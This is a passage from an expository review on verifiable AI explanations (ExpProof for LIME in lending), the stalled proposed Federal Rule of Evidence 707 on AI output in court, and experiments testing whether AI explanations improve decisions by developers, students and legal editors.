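1. **Commit.** The lender publishes the commitment to its weights. The model's general structure is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
2. **Choose the altered applications.** The lender commits to a secret random number, and the customer sends another with her application. A fixed formula generates the altered applications from the sum of the two numbers, so the lender cannot pick copies that make it look good.
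3. **Run the model.** The lender computes the model's decision for each copy and proves that it used the committed weights.
4. **Fit the scores.** The lender finds the feature weights and proves that they are close to the best possible ones.
5. **Verify.** The customer receives the decision, the explanation and the proof, and her computer checks the proof.

The fourth step uses a shortcut, because repeating the whole fitting procedure inside a proof would be slow. Let *l*(*w*) be the error that LIME tries to minimise by choosing the feature weights *w*. A related function *g*(*u*, *v*) never exceeds the smallest possible error, whichever permitted values of *u* and *v* the lender supplies. If

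*l*(*w*) − *g*(*u*, *v*) ≤ *ε*,

the error is within *ε* of the minimum. The proof only has to confirm this inequality.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets, two of them about credit, with 300 altered copies per explanation. For neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate on a server with 64 processors and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes. At that rate, one server would take just over ten days to generate proofs for 10,000 refusals. That is practical for a lender, but the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, and a larger model would require more computation. The proof software also required rounding the weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent.

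For a customer like CK, this would close much of the gap that the Court of Justice left. She could check that her explanation came from the model that scored her, and no judge would have to examine the lender's trade secrets to confirm it.

But she may still learn very little from a correctly computed explanation. In the tests, each explanation listed only five features, so district would not appear if it ranked sixth. If the applicant is so far below the pass mark that the model refuses all 300 altered copies, LIME has no difference to explain. Yadav and colleagues address this with a variant called BorderLIME, which moves away from the application in several directions until the decision changes, and explains the model at the nearest point where it does. A proof for BorderLIME takes almost five minutes, and the explanation is for an applicant who differs from the real one.

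ExpProof also can't detect a model trained to give innocuous explanations for biased decisions, because the lender could commit to that model, run LIME correctly and produce a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that preventing it would require a further proof of how the lender trained the model. The proof also doesn't show whether the applicant's data is accurate or whether district is a proxy for ethnicity.

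A cryptographic commitment to the model may be more useful than the explanation. If a lender publishes a commitment whenever it deploys a model, an auditor who later receives a frozen copy can confirm that it is the deployed model and run whatever tests she wants instead of relying on LIME.

### AI output as evidence in American courts

If the dispute reaches federal court, the lender might offer a software analysis as evidence that ethnicity played no part in its decisions. If an expert witness presents the analysis, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The lender must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.

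It is less clear what happens if an employee who merely ran the software presents the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an extreme example from a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The machine's output had to meet Rule 702's four conditions if that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

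According to the law firm Proskauer, the Department of Justice, which had voted against publishing the proposed rule, argued that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Trial lawyers objected that "machine-generated" could include location data and surveillance footage, which courts have long admitted. Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the experts needed to analyse complex systems.

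The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that its wording would encourage unreliable evidence. The concern is understandable, because a rule that sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert could seem to invite parties to do without one. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* defends the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

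The Committee revised the draft in response. The new text, set out in Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), refers to "artificial intelligence" and keeps the four conditions. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. These changes address the complaints about wording and about doing without experts, but they make the rule more expensive to satisfy. A refused applicant who wanted to present her own AI analysis of the lender's decisions would normally need an expert too.

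On 7 May 2026 the Committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and instead to consult specialists in AI and law at its autumn meeting, partly to determine whether it needed a new rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. The Committee is drafting a different rule for deepfakes, which raise the separate question of whether evidence is genuine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Bellin's article proposes using hearsay law instead, but the Committee thought the hearsay rule probably would not apply because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.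 For now, Rule 702 governs experts who rely on AI, and courts have no equivalent rule for other witnesses.

### Showing reliability without an explanation

Under the notes to the revised draft of Rule 707, a court should usually find that a party has not proved an AI system reliable if nobody can explain how it reached a result. The party can still prove reliability without that explanation by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate. In exceptional cases, convincing tests could be enough even without an expert.

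Testing the system is sensible when the dispute is about whether the output is correct, as with a facial recognition match. Testers can run the system on many pairs of photographs whose subjects they know and count its mistakes. A low error rate on similar photographs is better evidence than a plausible account of which facial features the system compared.

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate for a minority. If a sixth of the people in a test belong to a minority, and a system is wrong about 15 per cent of them and 3 per cent of everyone else, its overall error rate is only 5 per cent. Under the draft notes, courts should therefore consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether testers validated the system in similar circumstances.

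Credit models are harder to validate because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It can measure how many approved applicants defaulted, but not how many refused applicants would have repaid. If the model wrongly refuses people from certain districts, those mistakes will be missing from its record.

Even perfect validation would not answer the lawyer's question about her client. A model can predict repayment accurately and still use district as a proxy for ethnicity, and the proxy may be one reason it is accurate. The but-for test can show whether district caused the refusal. It requires access to the model but no explanation from the lender.

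The draft notes also list access among the things a court should consider: what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can use it, for instance under a research licence. A court can ask similar questions when applying the reliability conditions of Rule 702. If a lender offers its own attribution scores through an expert but refuses to let the applicant's expert query the model, the court would have good reason to give those scores little weight.

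## Whether explanations improve professional decisions

A lawyer or developer may find an explanation clear and convincing and still make the same mistakes as without it. State and colleagues collected legal experts' opinions of explanations, and researchers in several surveys asked developers what they wanted from explanations, but these opinions don't show whether explanations improve decisions. To test that, researchers have to give people decisions with known right answers, vary the explanations and compare the results.

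### Accepting more advice and deciding better

Suppose a developer reviews 100 patches that a coding agent presents as correct, but only 60 are. Researchers would record how many correct patches she accepts, how many wrong ones she rejects and how many decisions she gets right overall. They would also record how long she takes, which this example leaves out.

| Explanation | Correct patches accepted (of 60) | Wrong patches rejected (of 40) | All patches accepted | Right decisions |
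|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 24 | 58 | 66 |
| Persuasive | 51 | 15 | 76 | 66 |
| Easy to check | 51 | 33 | 58 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation makes her accept 18 more patches, so a vendor could truthfully say that it increased trust. But she gets no more decisions right, and she lets 25 wrong patches into the program instead of 16. With the easy-to-check explanation, she accepts as many patches as with no explanation but gets 18 more decisions right.

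In general, the accuracy of a person working with an AI is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*r*

where *q* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* is the share of those that the person accepts, and *r* is the share of wrong answers that she replaces with the right one. If the only choices are to accept or reject a patch, rejecting a wrong one is enough. In a multiple-choice test she also has to find the right answer herself.

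Evaluations should also compare the assisted person's accuracy with what the person and the AI would each achieve alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies that credited explanations with improving people's accuracy. In one, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone reached 87.0 per cent, so people may have improved just by deferring to it.

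Judging a decision-maker by the outcome can be unfair when the outcome is partly luck. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that get the same AI advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. They would instead ask whether the decision-maker followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than she would. Outcomes are a fairer measure for a citation or a patch, because its correctness doesn't depend on future events.

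### An experiment with law-school admission questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The students were not practising lawyers, and the questions test reasoning rather than legal knowledge. ChatGPT-5 had answered the questions in advance, and the researchers chose ten on which it got six right and four wrong. There were four groups of 20 students, and each student earned money for every correct answer.

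| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A student who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 60 per cent. Only the group with model-written explanations scored higher, and they still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether these students would have done better alone.

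The probabilities may have been unhelpful because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability. The researchers obtained the probabilities by asking the model how confident it was.

It is more surprising that the model's explanations beat the experts'. This may be partly because of how the two sets were written. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on how each answer option related to the argument, which would help a student compare the options. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who took explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote their own arguments for the wrong options. When the AI was wrong, students with expert explanations may therefore have read a deliberately persuasive case for the wrong answer.

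The advantage of 17 percentage points over expert explanations is large, but the groups were small. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected mistakes. Two different measures are unlikely to give identical statistics, so one may be a copying error.

The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 students, in five groups of 20, did visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was again right 60 per cent of the time. Students without the AI solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a model-written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. They solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant difference between the groups. Students with model-written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5 per cent for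 those with probabilities, although this difference could be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment, 27 students first solved such puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

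Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because readers must translate the words into shapes and positions to solve a visual problem. The experiments can't confirm this, because the two kinds of puzzle also involved different AI models, and groups given different kinds of help did not all see the same puzzles.

### Explanations that make people accept right and wrong advice

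Bansal and colleagues had earlier used LSAT questions with about 100 online workers in each group. Their AI was right on 65 per cent of the questions, and people working alone had scored 67 per cent in a pilot. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored about 20 per cent higher than unaided workers. Adding an explanation produced no significant further gain.

The results were similar when workers judged whether beer reviews were positive. They were 82 per cent accurate alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. In both tasks, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the patch example.

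Book reviews were an exception, because highlights improved accuracy on them by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, which may have taught them to be more careful.

In the LSAT task, 63 per cent of workers found the AI's help useful when it gave one argument if it was confident and two if it was not, compared with 45 per cent when they saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, so the workers' ratings would have been a misleading measure of whether the arguments improved their decisions.

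### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions on AI advice only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. A simple calculation shows why the cost of checking matters. Let *s* be the time a person needs to solve a problem herself, *c* the time she needs to check the AI's answer with its explanation, and *q* the probability that the AI is right. If she checks first and solves the problem only when the answer fails, she needs *c* + (1 − *q*)*s* on average. This is less than *s* when

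*c* < *qs*.

If an AI is right 60 per cent of the time and a professional needs ten minutes to solve a problem herself, checking the AI's answer first saves time on average only if the check takes less than six minutes. This calculation assumes that she never misjudges whether the answer is right. A list of the AI's most important inputs usually saves her no time.

How much a person gains from an AI's help also depends on their own skill. In an example by Fok and Weld, two people can tell perfectly when an image classifier is right, but it is right only 10 per cent of the time. One of them is 80 per cent accurate alone and reaches 82 per cent with the classifier, while the other goes from 50 to 55 per cent.

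Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They classified five as cases where the explanation made checking possible, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation worked too. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations made checking possible after the experiments were over. A stronger test would first measure how much time and effort checking takes, then predict which explanations would help.

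The LSAT results fit the theory fairly well. Fok and Weld consider the task of finding the nearest of a maze's three exits. They predict that showing only the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because a person would still have to find the paths to the other two, but that showing all three paths would help. The model-written LSAT explanations similarly covered every option. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers and found no significant gain, but their explanations argued for each answer whether or not it was right. An experiment could separate these possibilities by having one model write both kinds of explanation for the same questions.

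The results from the visual puzzles are harder to interpret. Explanations did not improve accuracy, even though a student could in principle check a stated rule against the panels. Checking may have taken almost as much work as solving, but nobody measured how much work either took.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds some indirect support from a 2026 fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers. The workers overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They found explanations particularly helpful when the AI was right or very confident. Workers who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

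### Explanations of coding-agent failures

When a coding agent fails, a developer can read its trace, the full record of its messages, tool calls and errors. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared three ways of presenting this information to ten software developers with up to five years' experience and ten people in roles such as product management and design. Participants saw a raw trace, a trace with an explanation from a general-purpose language model of their choice, or a structured report with a diagram of the run, a cause from a fixed list of failure types and recommended fixes.

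| Measure | Raw trace | General explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers: accuracy on the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others: accuracy on the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

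These are large improvements, and a good summary plausibly helps more than hundreds of lines of log. However, each participant saw only one failure in each format. The structured report also recommended fixes, and the experts who graded participants' proposed fixes noted that these recommendations had directly improved the proposals. The scores for fixes therefore partly measure the quality of the report's advice.

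The failures may also have been unusually easy to explain. Of the 32 that Joshi collected, 18 occurred because the agent reached its limit on attempts, which was as low as one in some runs. The system classified 26 of the 32 failures correctly. Joshi does not report how participants responded to wrong classifications, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rejected a convincing but mistaken cause.

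An older experiment, reported in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, did include wrong advice. It tested a repair tool, AutoSD, on 14 students and 6 professional developers. AutoSD explains a patch by giving a hypothesis about the fault, an experiment it ran in a debugger and the values it observed. Each participant judged four correct patches and two wrong ones, and saw explanations for three of them.

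Participants took about as long with explanations as without. Explanations improved accuracy on five of the study's six patches for real bugs, including both wrong patches. Accuracy fell on one artificial bug, where the participants who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only about five people judged each patch with an explanation, so one answer could change accuracy on that patch by 20 percentage points.

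These results suggest that observed values can help a developer judge a repair. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because the developer can run the same experiment herself. But only one of the six professionals was satisfied with the explanations, compared with more than half of the students. The professionals wanted explanations to refer to the program's specification or business purpose. They said that without this, they would have to verify an explanation rigorously and would still gain little from it.

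### Reading judgments and other legal documents

*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of the same name that explains court judgments, rather than an AI's own output, to people without legal training. The system shows a summary, a timeline and a graph of the court's reasoning, each with links to the relevant passages. Sixteen participants each read one Chinese theft judgment as a PDF and a similar one in JudgmentLens, and answered five questions about each. The researchers varied which judgment and which format came first.

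Participants took 28.9 per cent less time with JudgmentLens than with the PDF, averaging 10.4 minutes rather than 14.7, and reported a lower workload. Their average comprehension score was also higher with JudgmentLens, at 8.81 out of 10 compared with 7.75, but this difference could be due to chance. They felt that they understood the judgment considerably better, and this improvement was clearer than the one in their scores.

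The study's design supports a conclusion about lay readers' speed and effort, but not about whether they would notice a mistake, because the researchers had already checked the system's facts, rulings and linked passages by hand. Participants could use the links to check an interpretation, but they rated the PDF itself as easier to verify.

Participants later read a third judgment using the PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek. One participant said they did not know what to ask without knowing which points mattered. This part of the study always came last and used a different case, so it doesn't show which system works better.

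Experiments on legal work usually recruit law students. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues report that, in a study of 206 students, AI-generated highlighting of legal complaints reduced the time taken by 30 per cent compared with no AI help. In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (2023), the same researchers found that adding highlights to an AI-written summary did not change which parts of a complaint students spent their time on. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* reports no demonstrable improvement in speed or accuracy when 61 people saw highlighted case text.

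Results from law students may not carry over to experienced lawyers. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes an experiment in which law students who began with stronger analyses sometimes made them worse by adopting an AI's revisions. An explanation that helps a beginner might similarly distract an expert, but testing this would require an experiment that includes both.

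None of these experiments measured whether explanations make practising lawyers' decisions more accurate. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, but its pilot had only two legal editors, both trained lawyers with more than ten years' experience of the editing software. They reviewed AI-written summaries of the allegations in court cases. Highlights based on the model's attention scores, which indicate how much weight it gave each word of the source, saved time on most cases, and the median saving per case was 37 per cent. Highlights of source sentences with similar wording saved almost no time.

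The results cover speed and trust, but not whether the editors caught more errors. The impression that the system had looked at the whole case increased trust "even if it got it wrong". One editor took the absence of strong highlights as a sign that the case involved no injuries. But the system had attention scores for only about the first 4,800 words and left the rest unhighlighted, so an injury mentioned near the end of a longer case would not have been highlighted.
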